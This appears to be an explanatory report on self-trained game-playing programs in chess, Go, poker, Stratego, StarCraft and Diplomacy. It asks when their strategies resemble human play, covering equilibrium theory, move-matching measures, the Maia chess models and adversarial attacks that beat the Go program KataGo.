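# When self-trained agents play like people and when they do not

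## Self-play and the six games

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having it play against current or past copies of itself. The program needs the rules and a way to score a finished game, but not examples of good play. Self-play produced strong backgammon programs in the 1990s and was used to train the programs that now beat the best people at chess, Go, poker and Stratego.

A program trained this way may never have been exposed to human moves, so it need not play as people do. Sometimes it does anyway, and rediscovers openings that people took centuries to work out. In other cases its play looks strange to experts, or it does well against copies of itself but badly in games with people. In this report, a humanlike strategy is one that skilled people would choose, recognise or be able to play alongside. Any other strategy is alien, and it may be stronger than human play,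 weaker or equally good. Much of the evidence comes from chess, Go, poker, Stratego, StarCraft and Diplomacy, which differ in how many people play, what the players can see and how far they must cooperate. The programs also differ in their training. Some studied human games before or during self-play, and others trained from scratch with no human games.

### Play, score, adjust, repeat

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is the simplest example of the loop. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied it to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero uses a neural network, a large formula with millions of numerical settings that training changes. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's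 probability of each action in each situation. AlphaZero's settings start at random, so its first games are random too.

To choose a move, the program plays out many imagined continuations. It spends most of them on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, with some allowance for moves it has hardly tried. The share of attention that each move ends up with forms a second set of probabilities, usually better than the network's first guess. The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then supply a score: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the settings to make the following quantity smaller:

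$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the actual score and v is the forecast, so the first term penalises bad forecasts. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π. The third keeps the settings θ from growing too large, and c controls how strongly it does so. The adjusted network then plays the next games. Silver and colleagues made 700,000 such adjustments, each on a batch of 4,096 positions. In chess, the program overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after about four hours.

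Poker programs use the same self-play loop but calculate their updates differently. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which also began by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, the program reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called regret, and is more likely to choose actions with higher regret next time. The main computation took eight days on a single 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time.

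Plain self-play can also cycle. A program that learns rock-paper-scissors by always switching to whatever beats its latest self will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time without getting any better. To deal with the same problem in StarCraft, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained their agent AlphaStar against a league of current and past opponents. The regret method deals with it by averaging. In the two-player case, the average of all the policies produced during training converges even if the latest policy keeps changing. For Stratego, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the rewards to keep each policy near a reference policy, let training converge,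 made the result the new reference and repeated the process.

### Equilibrium and the minimax guarantee

All of these methods try to reach an equilibrium, at least in two-player games. Rock-paper-scissors, the smallest useful example, is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If a player always chooses rock, an opponent who notices can win every round. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each is using a mixed strategy, a policy that picks at random among actions with set probabilities. Every opponent averages exactly zero against that policy. If both players use it, neither gains by changing policy alone, and a set of policies with that property is called an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium).

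Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of equilibrium play. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in their paper on the poker program Libratus, define it as how much more a policy loses against the worst possible opponent than an exact solution of the game would. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties a quarter, gaining an average of 1/4 per round. Equilibrium play would lose nothing on average, so the player's exploitability is 1/4. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1.

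John von Neumann proved the central theorem about such games in 1928. It states that each player has a policy that secures a certain average result whatever the opponent does, and that what one player can secure is exactly what the other can be held to. Write x for the first player's mixed strategy, y for the second player's, and A for the table of payoffs to the first player. Then

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} A y \;=\; v \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\top} A y$$

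The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows x and chooses the most harmful reply. The right side is the lowest average payoff to which the second player can hold the first. Both sides equal v, the value of the game, which is zero for rock-paper-scissors. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2026) derive the corollary that a pair of policies in these games is an equilibrium exactly when both policies are minimax.

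This guarantees that a program playing its part of an equilibrium will not lose on average to any opponent, provided the game favours neither side or the players take turns at the better side. The program may only break even, as in rock-paper-scissors. In larger games, though, as Brown and Sandholm point out in the Pluribus paper, opponents sometimes choose bad actions, and an equilibrium policy gains from them without having to detect them.

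A large game can have many equilibria, and a program that trained alone might settle on a different one from its opponents. This does no harm in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose the first player's policy comes from one equilibrium and the second player's from another. The first policy secures an average of at least v, the value of the game, against any opponent, and the second holds any opponent to an average of at most v. When the two meet, the average result is therefore exactly v, and neither player can improve on it by changing policy alone, so the new pair is also an equilibrium. Shah, in lecture slides at the University of Toronto, states more generally that the equilibria are exactly the pairs in which the first player's policy secures v and the second player's policy holds the first player to v.

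This is why a program can play in a style no person has ever used, against someone who has never seen it, and still not lose on average if the style is part of an equilibrium. The theorem removes the penalty for such play but gives no reason to expect it. The penalty returns when there are three or more players or a need to cooperate, because equilibria that players choose separately may then be incompatible.

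The guarantee also holds only for exact equilibria, and programs trained on large games only approximate them. Beating people is poor evidence of how close the approximation is. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA on a two-player version of Diplomacy. It averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players of that version, after a correction for luck. The team then froze DORA and trained a second program solely to beat it, which won 90.5% of the time. They attribute this to the attacker having an easier job against a fixed opponent, since it need not balance the probabilities of its own actions. In Stratego, Perolat and colleagues explain, researchers cannot even measure how close the agent is to equilibrium during training, because they would have to compute the best possible reply to it repeatedly.

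### The rules of the six games

Hidden information means facts about the state of the game that some players cannot see. It makes the value of a move depend on how often the player makes it, whereas in a game without hidden information a player can in principle look for the single best move and make it every time. If a poker player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents who know this will fold whenever they see a bet, and the best hand will win almost nothing. Playing well with hidden information therefore usually requires mixed strategies.

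**Chess.** Two players move six kinds of pieces on a board of 64 squares, and each tries to trap the other's king. Both see the whole board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) uses estimates of about 35 legal moves per position and about 80 moves per game.

**Go.** Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and each tries to control more of the board. Both players again see the whole board. The same estimates give about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, so checking every line of play is impossible.

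**Poker.** The research mostly concerns no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards and all players share up to five face-up cards. Over four rounds of betting, players can fold, match the current bet or raise it by almost any amount. There are 1,326 possible private hands, but the two-player game has about 10^161 decision points, largely because players can choose from so many bet sizes.

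In **Stratego**, two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret, then take turns moving them, and the first to capture the other's flag wins. Each player can see where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players learn their types and the weaker piece leaves the board, or both leave if they are equal. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements above 10^33.

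**StarCraft II.** This is a real-time video game in which players gather resources, build structures and command up to hundreds of units in battle. Each player chooses one of three races with different units and sees only enemy units within view of their own units. Professionals play one against one, and a game of about ten minutes contains thousands of actions.

**Diplomacy.** Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres; control of 18 wins the game. All players reveal their orders simultaneously, and a unit can support another player's attack, so progress usually depends on temporary alliances. In no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages, players can signal their intentions only through their moves. Players can see the whole board but must choose their orders without knowing what the others will order, which is enough to make mixed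 strategies necessary.

### The main systems and what they learned from

| System | Game | Players | Hidden from each player | Human games in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | 2 | Nothing | Yes, before self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 2 | Nothing | No |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | 2 | Nothing | No |
| Libratus | Poker | 2 | The opponent's cards | No |
| Pluribus | Poker | 6 | The other players' cards | No |
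| DeepNash | Stratego | 2 | Types of the opponent's pieces | No |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | 2 | Types of the opponent's pieces | No |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 2 | Enemy units out of view | Yes, before and during self-play |
| DORA | No-press Diplomacy | 2 or 7 | The others' orders for the turn | No |
| Diplodocus | No-press Diplomacy | 7 | The others' orders for the turn | Yes, before and during self-play |

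AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, was only partly self-taught. Silver and colleagues first trained a network on 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server, until it could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. Self-play then improved a copy of that network until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. Yet the finished program used the original, human-imitating network to propose moves, because the search worked better with it. The team guessed that people consider a wider spread of promising moves, whereas self-play had led the copy to favour a single best move. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that after three days of training from random play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

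The "no" for Libratus needs a small qualification. Its methods used no human games, but during its 120,000-hand match against four professionals, the program used their bets to decide which gaps in its strategy to fill. It found the new replies through equilibrium calculations and did not copy the professionals' play. The two Stratego agents need no such qualification. DeepNash, built by Perolat and colleagues, won 42 of 50 ranked games on the internet platform Gravon. Ataraxos, from Sokota and colleagues, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

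AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human players, relied on human examples in three ways. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to imitate recorded human games. During the self-play that followed, they penalised it whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation-trained policy, and in part of the training they rewarded it for following strategies sampled from human games, such as the order in which a player constructs buildings. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, similarly kept Diplodocus's policy close to a separate policy trained to imitate people.

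Neither AlphaStar nor Diplodocus can therefore show what self-play alone would find. If AlphaStar opens a game much as a professional would, imitation is enough to explain the similarity, whether or not the rules of StarCraft also favor that opening. Diplodocus can at least be compared with DORA, which learned under the same rules without human games, and AlphaGo can be compared with AlphaGo Zero in the same way. AlphaStar has no such counterpart among these ten systems, so a direct comparison of its play with that of DeepNash or Ataraxos cannot separate the effect of the game from the effect of the training data.

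## How humanlike play is measured

Researchers judge whether an agent's play is humanlike in four main ways. They count how often its moves match the moves people choose, ask experts whether they are playing against a person, pair the agent with human partners, or search its network for concepts that people use. These measures can give conflicting results, so calling an agent "humanlike" means little without saying which one was used.

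### Agreement with the moves people choose

Top-move agreement is the share of positions in which the agent's most probable move is also the most common human move. Suppose a position offers three moves, A, B and C. People choose them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and an agent chooses them with probabilities 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. People most often choose A and the agent most often chooses C, so the agreement for this position is zero.

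Few chess positions recur after the opening, so there is usually a record of only one person's move in each. Most studies therefore measure move-matching accuracy, which is how often the agent's top move is the one the person played. In the example, an agent whose top move is A would match 70% of the time, the highest rate possible, while one whose top move is C would match 5% of the time.

Both figures ignore how the agent divides the rest of its probability. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two policies across all the moves. Write q(a) for the agent's probability of move a and p(a) for people's. The divergence of the agent from people is then

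$$D(q \,\Vert\, p) = \sum_a q(a)\,\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} = 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.70} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.25} + 0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.05} \approx 1.93$$

The divergence is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms, and a value of zero means that the policies are identical. The value here is large because the agent chooses C 16 times as often as people do. Swapping p and q gives 1.45 nats, since each move is then weighted by how often people choose it, so a report should state which direction was used. In the original direction, the divergence becomes infinite if the agent ever makes a move that people never make.

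Accuracy can rank a less humanlike agent above a more humanlike one. Rautureau, in *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents*, notes that a policy does not score 100% when matched against itself, and that agents that always make the same move tend to score higher. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, use a version called expected accuracy, the probability that the agent gives to the human move. If people play move A 70% of the time and two other moves 25% and 5% of the time, an agent that copied these probabilities exactly would score 0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05², or 55.5%, while an agent that always played A would score 70%. The KL divergence from the human probabilities is zero for the exact copy and 0.36 nats for the agent that always plays A.

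The difference matters most in games that call for mixed strategies, such as poker. Suppose people bluff with a certain hand 20% of the time and an agent bluffs with it 45% of the time. Both choose not to bluff more than half the time, so top-move agreement is perfect even though the agent bluffs more than twice as often.

### The Maia studies

Chess offers the most data on human choices, because the website Lichess has recorded over a billion games between players of known rating. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) sorted such games into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. The average Lichess player is rated about 1525. They dropped the first ten turns of each game, which players often know by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock. They then had three families of programs choose a move in each of the remaining positions,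 about 500,000 per band.

Stockfish, a conventional engine, at the time judged positions by rules that human experts had written. It matched the human move 33–41% of the time, depending on how far ahead it could search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learned from scratch. The best score was 26% for an early, barely trained version and 46% for the strongest. Maia has a network like Leela's but learned only from human games, with a separate version trained on 12 million games for each rating band. Every version matched at least 46% of moves in every band, and the best reached 52.9%.

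Choosing randomly among the legal moves would match people's moves only a few percent of the time. But some of the agreement is still easy to achieve, because many positions have one obviously good move, such as recapturing a piece, and every program matched people more often in those positions.

Leela learned without human games, yet it matched human play better than Stockfish, which used human-written rules. The strongest Leela chose the same move as the 1900-level Maia in 63% of positions, but matched the strongest Stockfish in only 47%. The comparison does not show why Leela played more like people, because the two engines also search differently and Leela shares its network design with Maia.

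Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine Maias with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. They compared it with the older programs on games from December 2019:

| Program | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
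| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Leela trails Maia-2 at matching human moves by about 12 percentage points for the weakest group of players and 6 for the strongest, so its play is more like that of strong players than weak ones. Tang and colleagues note that even the same player will not always repeat a move in the same position, so 100% is not the right standard for comparison.

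Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present the latest model, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. It matched the human move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from 2022, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maias. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, retested Maia-3 on games from May 2026. It scored 57.5% with the usual exclusions, and 55.5% when they included the fastest games, the openings and the moves made in time trouble.

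Dziwniel and Lu also showed that models with nearly the same overall accuracy can differ in how closely they imitate people under time pressure. They trained two otherwise similar imitators and gave only one of them the players' remaining time. Overall accuracy was 56.2% with the clock and 55.5% without it. But in positions where players had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time, the model with the clock 11.4%, and the model without it 9.5%. The model without the clock also predicted that people would think for 3.1 seconds in these positions, but they took 1.2, so an opponent that paused as long as the model predicted would be easy to identify as a machine.

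These comparisons also pool many players together. Rautureau found that the average policy of players in a rating band is spread more widely across choices than the policies of the individual players. An agent could therefore match the average well without playing like any one of them.

### Recognition, partnership and concepts

The oldest of the four approaches is to ask people to recognise a machine. In 1948, two years before his better-known conversational test, Alan Turing described a game in which a judge plays chess against a machine and against a rather poor human player. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) quotes his prediction that the judge may find it "quite difficult to tell which he is playing".

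*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a modern version of this test with 12 chess players rated 1700 or above. Their opponents included two language models that could consult a chess engine. Players identified the model that received only a written summary of the position as a machine in 72% of trials, compared with 39% for the model that also received the engine's internal numerical representation. The first model had matched human moves 45% of the time and the second 53%, so a modest difference in accuracy accompanied a large difference in recognition, though 12 judges is a small panel.

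Judges can notice things that move matching leaves out, such as pacing and whether moves follow a consistent plan, but they also bring expectations about machines. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue's sophisticated play in one game surprised Garry Kasparov so much that he accused its makers of cheating. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he maintained the charge for nearly 20 years. *Navigates Like Me* (2023), a study of agents moving through a 3D video game, suggests that judges' accuracy depended more on fixed beliefs about AI than on familiarity with games.

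Recognition and move matching can give different results, as they did for Allie, a chess agent that learned from human games. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), Allie and a Maia baseline played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Many praised Allie as humanlike, but a repeated complaint was that it blundered late in the game, even though its move-matching accuracy was highest in the last few turns. The players knew they faced a bot, which may have affected their judgment, and people blunder late in games too.

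Cross-play tests an agent with players it did not train with. When those players are people, it shows whether they can work with the agent, which move matching can only suggest. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used chess variants in which a strong engine and a weaker one form a team. Engines built to find near-optimal moves made poor partners. Agents designed with the weaker partner in mind did better than an AlphaZero-style engine, even though they were worse at ordinary chess. The weaker partners were also programs, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

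A cross-play score should also be compared with a human score. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best documented average for an agent with human partners at the time was 15.8 points, compared with 17 for pairs of people on an online platform. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that the team's score only weakly predicted how much people liked their AI partner, so even a good score does not mean that people enjoyed the partnership.

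Some researchers look for human concepts inside a network instead of studying its behaviour. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a concept such as "this player still has both bishops" from the numbers inside the network. Litman (2026) explains in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* that AlphaZero is a good subject because it never trained on human data and so cannot have copied the concepts it contains. But a successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept to choose its moves. Looking only for human concepts also misses anything the network has learned that people have not, a gap that *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* sets out to fill.

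How humanlike AlphaZero and its copy Leela appear depends on the measure. Many commentators called AlphaZero's style more human than that of earlier engines, and probes detect human concepts in its network. Leela matches people's moves less often than Maia does but more often than Stockfish does. An engine of this type does badly as a partner for a weaker player.

### Alien, superhuman and mistaken play

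In the three-move example, the agent's top move, C, might be better than A, worse, or equally good. Top-move agreement and KL divergence don't measure move quality, so judging it requires a separate measure, such as game results or a strong engine's assessment of each move.

Stronger play is not always less humanlike. In the 2020 Maia study, the strongest version of Stockfish predicted the moves of even fairly weak players better than nearly all its weakened versions did, though it was far stronger than those players. Leela's agreement with human moves rose as it learned. In the 2024 tests, three versions of Leela that differed greatly in strength averaged between 43.6% and 44.5% agreement. A recognition test can still confuse strength with unhumanlike play, since, as *Learning to Play* (2026) observes, a judge could identify a chess machine just because it plays too well.

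Weakening an engine does not make it humanlike. One of Allie's opponents praised it for making human mistakes, unlike the "absurd mistakes" of Stockfish at its lowest level. Errors can be humanlike, since Maia predicts people's blunders better than Leela does. Superhuman agents can also make mistakes. DORA beat top Diplomacy players but lost to a program trained against it.

### A baseline that moves

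People study strong programs and copy them, so the human play used for comparison changes too. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play the move it chose as move 37 against Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* replayed 300 years of human Go games with a program like AlphaGo Zero. The program's choices matched the human moves more often in later games, with a steep rise from 2017, when such programs became publicly available.

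In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality and novelty of their play rose after AlphaGo. A natural experiment suggests that access to Go programs was the cause. Korean players who could not use the programs while in the army did not improve significantly, but their peers with access did, according to the review *Computers and chess masters*.

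The Go program KataGo has a companion network that predicts human moves for a given rank and date. *KataGo v1.15.x* describes a sharp change between 2017 and 2018 in how professionals use the 3-3 invasion, a stone placed deep inside a corner that the opponent already holds. The same agent, if it favoured this invasion, could therefore be judged unlike human players when compared with games from 2015 but humanlike when compared with games from 2019.

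A comparison is cleanest when the human games were played before the program existed. Otherwise, it should at least include the date of the games. The Maia studies compared Leela with people who played in December 2019, two years after AlphaZero's chess results appeared. Some of those players may have learned from such programs, which would raise Leela's score for reasons unrelated to what self-play finds on its own.

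## Chess and Go: strategies when nothing is hidden

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned Go and chess without human games. People had already left a long record of play in both, so the strategies found through self-play can be compared with human ones. Because both players can see the whole position, a program can simply look for the best move.

### How the network and the search train each other

AlphaZero's network suggests moves and its search tests them. At each step, the search has to choose which move a to explore next from a position s. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule for AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero works in essentially the same way. The search takes the move with the largest value of

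$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

P is the probability that the network gives to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average forecast over the positions the move has led to so far. The second term is larger for moves that the network rates highly, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The constant c sets the term's weight.

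Suppose the network gives a natural-looking move a probability of 0.60 and an odd-looking one 0.05. After 100 visits, the natural move has had 90 visits with an average forecast of 0.10, and the odd move has had 10 with an average forecast of 0.40. With c = 1, the natural move scores 0.10 + 0.60 × 10/91, or about 0.17, and the odd one scores 0.40 + 0.05 × 10/11, or about 0.45. The next visit goes to the odd move, and so will most later visits if its forecasts stay high. Because the network then trains to match the visit counts, it will give the odd move a higher probability next time. AlphaGo Zero also mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, so that it could try even moves the network rated near zero.

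In self-play, the only outside feedback the program gets is the result of the finished game. It is not rewarded for moves that look sensible to people or penalised for moves that look odd. If it plays a human opening, that is because the opening did well in its games against itself. But a move only has to work against a copy of the program, which limits what the program can learn.

AlphaZero searches selectively. In chess, it examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's approach arguably more "human-like", but this describes how it looks for moves and is weak evidence about which ones it picks.

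### What AlphaGo Zero learned, and when

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run, which lasted three days. After three hours, it concentrated on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups safe from capture. At 70 hours, it played a balanced game with several battles at once, and White won by half a point.

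Over generations, Go players have worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki, that give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues show five professional joseki that appeared during their program's training, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. The dates they give show only when each joseki first appeared, and none exceeded a frequency of about 0.4%. Even the sequences the program played most often at some stage peaked at 3.5% or less, so the low frequencies of the professional joseki don't necessarily mean the program rated them as bad.

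AlphaGo Zero's preferred corner sequences changed as it improved. After 10 hours of training, the one it played most often included a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played a form of the 3-3 invasion that professionals also used, but it later switched to a variation that people had not known. A hobbyist's analysis, 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, describes another corner position in which Black did not make the traditional human reply in any of the published games. The analysis does not establish whether the program had tried that reply earlier in training and dropped it.

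AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later in its training than people do, who learn them in their first lessons. In a ladder, one player chases a group by repeatedly threatening to capture it, and the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. The chase works unless a stone on the far side blocks its path. Silver and colleagues call the delay surprising and do not explain it. A likely reason is that a person can follow a ladder by mentally repeating one simple step, whereas the program had to learn to judge the whole diagonal or search dozens of moves ahead. KataGo's developer later made ladders easier for KataGo by marking in the network's input which stones a ladder can capture.

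The team also compared AlphaGo Zero's network with one of the same design trained on amateur human games. The human-trained network matched 54.3% of professional moves and AlphaGo Zero's matched 49.0%, yet AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have been learning a qualitatively different strategy. But a larger version that trained for 40 days matched 51.3%, so at least between these two runs, the stronger program matched professional moves slightly more often. AlphaGo Zero's network also predicted the winners of professional games with an error of 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network.

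### Move 37

The most famous unhumanlike move in Go came from a program trained on human games. On move 37 of the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's on the side facing the centre. Professionals usually play this move on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which is conventionally thought to give the opponent too much secure territory underneath. Some commentators suspected a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, but AlphaGo won the game.

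AlphaGo's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play the move came from its network trained to imitate human players, which also proposed moves to the search. AlphaGo chose what to explore by almost the same rule as AlphaGo Zero, so the formula shows how the search can come to choose such an unlikely move. After 10,000 visits to a position, the second term for an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 is 0.01c, about the same as for a move with a probability of 0.30 that has already had 3,000 visits. Good forecasts can then raise the unlikely move above the rest. AlphaGo's forecasts came from a second network, trained on the results of self-play.

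Move 37 was very unlike human play, judging by AlphaGo's estimate that a person would choose it with a probability of 1 in 10,000. It shows that a program can depart sharply from human play even after training on human games, but it doesn't show what learning from scratch would produce. The estimate also describes the players on an internet Go server whose games AlphaGo had trained on, most of whom were not top professionals. There is no good way to check the estimate, because people have faced the position only once.

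### AlphaZero's openings and style

Silver and colleagues found that during training AlphaZero discovered and frequently played all 12 of the chess openings that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database. The French Defence, in which Black answers the advance of White's king's pawn by moving their own king's pawn one square, was common early in training and then faded. The Caro-Kann, another cautious reply to the same first move, declined later. Towards the end, AlphaZero favoured the English Opening and the Queen's Gambit, in which White uses the c-pawn to contest the centre from the side.

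AlphaZero could still beat Stockfish from the openings it dropped. It played a 100-game match from each of the 12 openings and won every match convincingly. From the normal starting position, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a later study of the program, found that basic openings spread quickly between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps and were then refined by further self-play. The timing depends on technical settings, such as how often the newest network takes over generating games. Some overlap with people was likely anyway, because White has only 20 possible first moves and few of them help to control the centre. The program kept some popular openings and gave up others, which is better evidence of agreement than the appearance of all 12.

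Grandmasters found more new ideas in the middle of the game. *Game Changer* (2019), by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, describes how AlphaZero gave up pawns and even pieces for pressure that brought an advantage only many moves later. It also describes how AlphaZero often advanced a rook's pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board, up to the enemy king and left it there to restrict the king's escape. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) quotes the Danish grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen, who compared watching AlphaZero to seeing how a superior species would play chess.

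The way AlphaZero judges positions helps explain its sacrifices. The 2016 version of Stockfish added up points for each piece and for features such as king safety, so losing a piece immediately lowered its score. AlphaZero's network predicts only the result of the game and has no built-in value for each piece. Human champions had also made long-term sacrifices, notably Tigran Petrosian in the 1950s and 1960s, so what was new was mostly how readily AlphaZero made them.

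### Rediscovery against the "alien" descriptions

Many of the strongest descriptions of alien-looking play concern games that AlphaGo played against itself, which DeepMind released in 2017. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* reports that the Chinese professional Shi Yue imagined that games from the far future would look like this. Michael Redmond, the highest-ranked Western player, spoke of "some inhuman element" in the play. Despite the article's title, the 55 games came from a version older than AlphaGo Zero, and all the versions before Zero first learned from human games. These comments therefore cannot show that learning from scratch makes play look alien.

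Computer play had astonished people before self-trained agents did. In 2006, commentators ridiculed a rook manoeuvre by the chess program Deep Fritz against the world champion Vladimir Kramnik, until it turned out to have provoked weaknesses around Kramnik's king. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* pairs this example with the reaction of Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player. After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, he concluded that computers had shown humans to be completely wrong about Go.

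The move-matching figures suggest a smaller difference. In a game of 150 moves, the larger AlphaGo Zero network's first choice would differ from the professional's about 73 times, compared with about 69 times for the human-trained network. A program that imitates people therefore disagrees with the professional almost as often, and a few striking moves per game could account for much of the impression of a larger difference.

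Redmond found it hard to "attach stories" to AlphaGo's moves. People teach and discuss Go by naming the purpose of a move, but AlphaGo fought several battles at once and made early moves in the centre whose purpose he could not identify. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths has argued that people divide problems into subgoals because their capacity for computation is limited. A program with more capacity can choose a move because it leads to a small advantage much later, without any intermediate goal that a commentator could name.

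Self-play in chess and Go recovers much of what people know about openings and local fights, but experts may still be unable to explain why the program chose a particular move. Redmond also suspected that AlphaGo was sometimes wrong, and that people might still handle a few heavily studied corner sequences better. This was hard to check because AlphaGo tended to avoid those sequences when playing itself.

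### Simple attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. The second program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and could look up the KataGo network's output for any position.

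The first attack exploited the way a game of Go ends. Play stops when both players pass, and KataGo's scoring rules gave a player no credit for an area that still contained enemy stones. Without search, KataGo passed too early and lost 99.9% of the games. Banning these early passes stopped the attack completely.

The second attack is harder to dismiss. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any person. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end home computers, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

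KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs can beat the attacker, as in rock, paper, scissors. This could not happen if KataGo played an exact equilibrium policy, so it must be far from equilibrium even though it plays far better than people do.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. The strategy is easy for people to understand, so it is strange that KataGo fails to detect a threat that a novice can learn to avoid.

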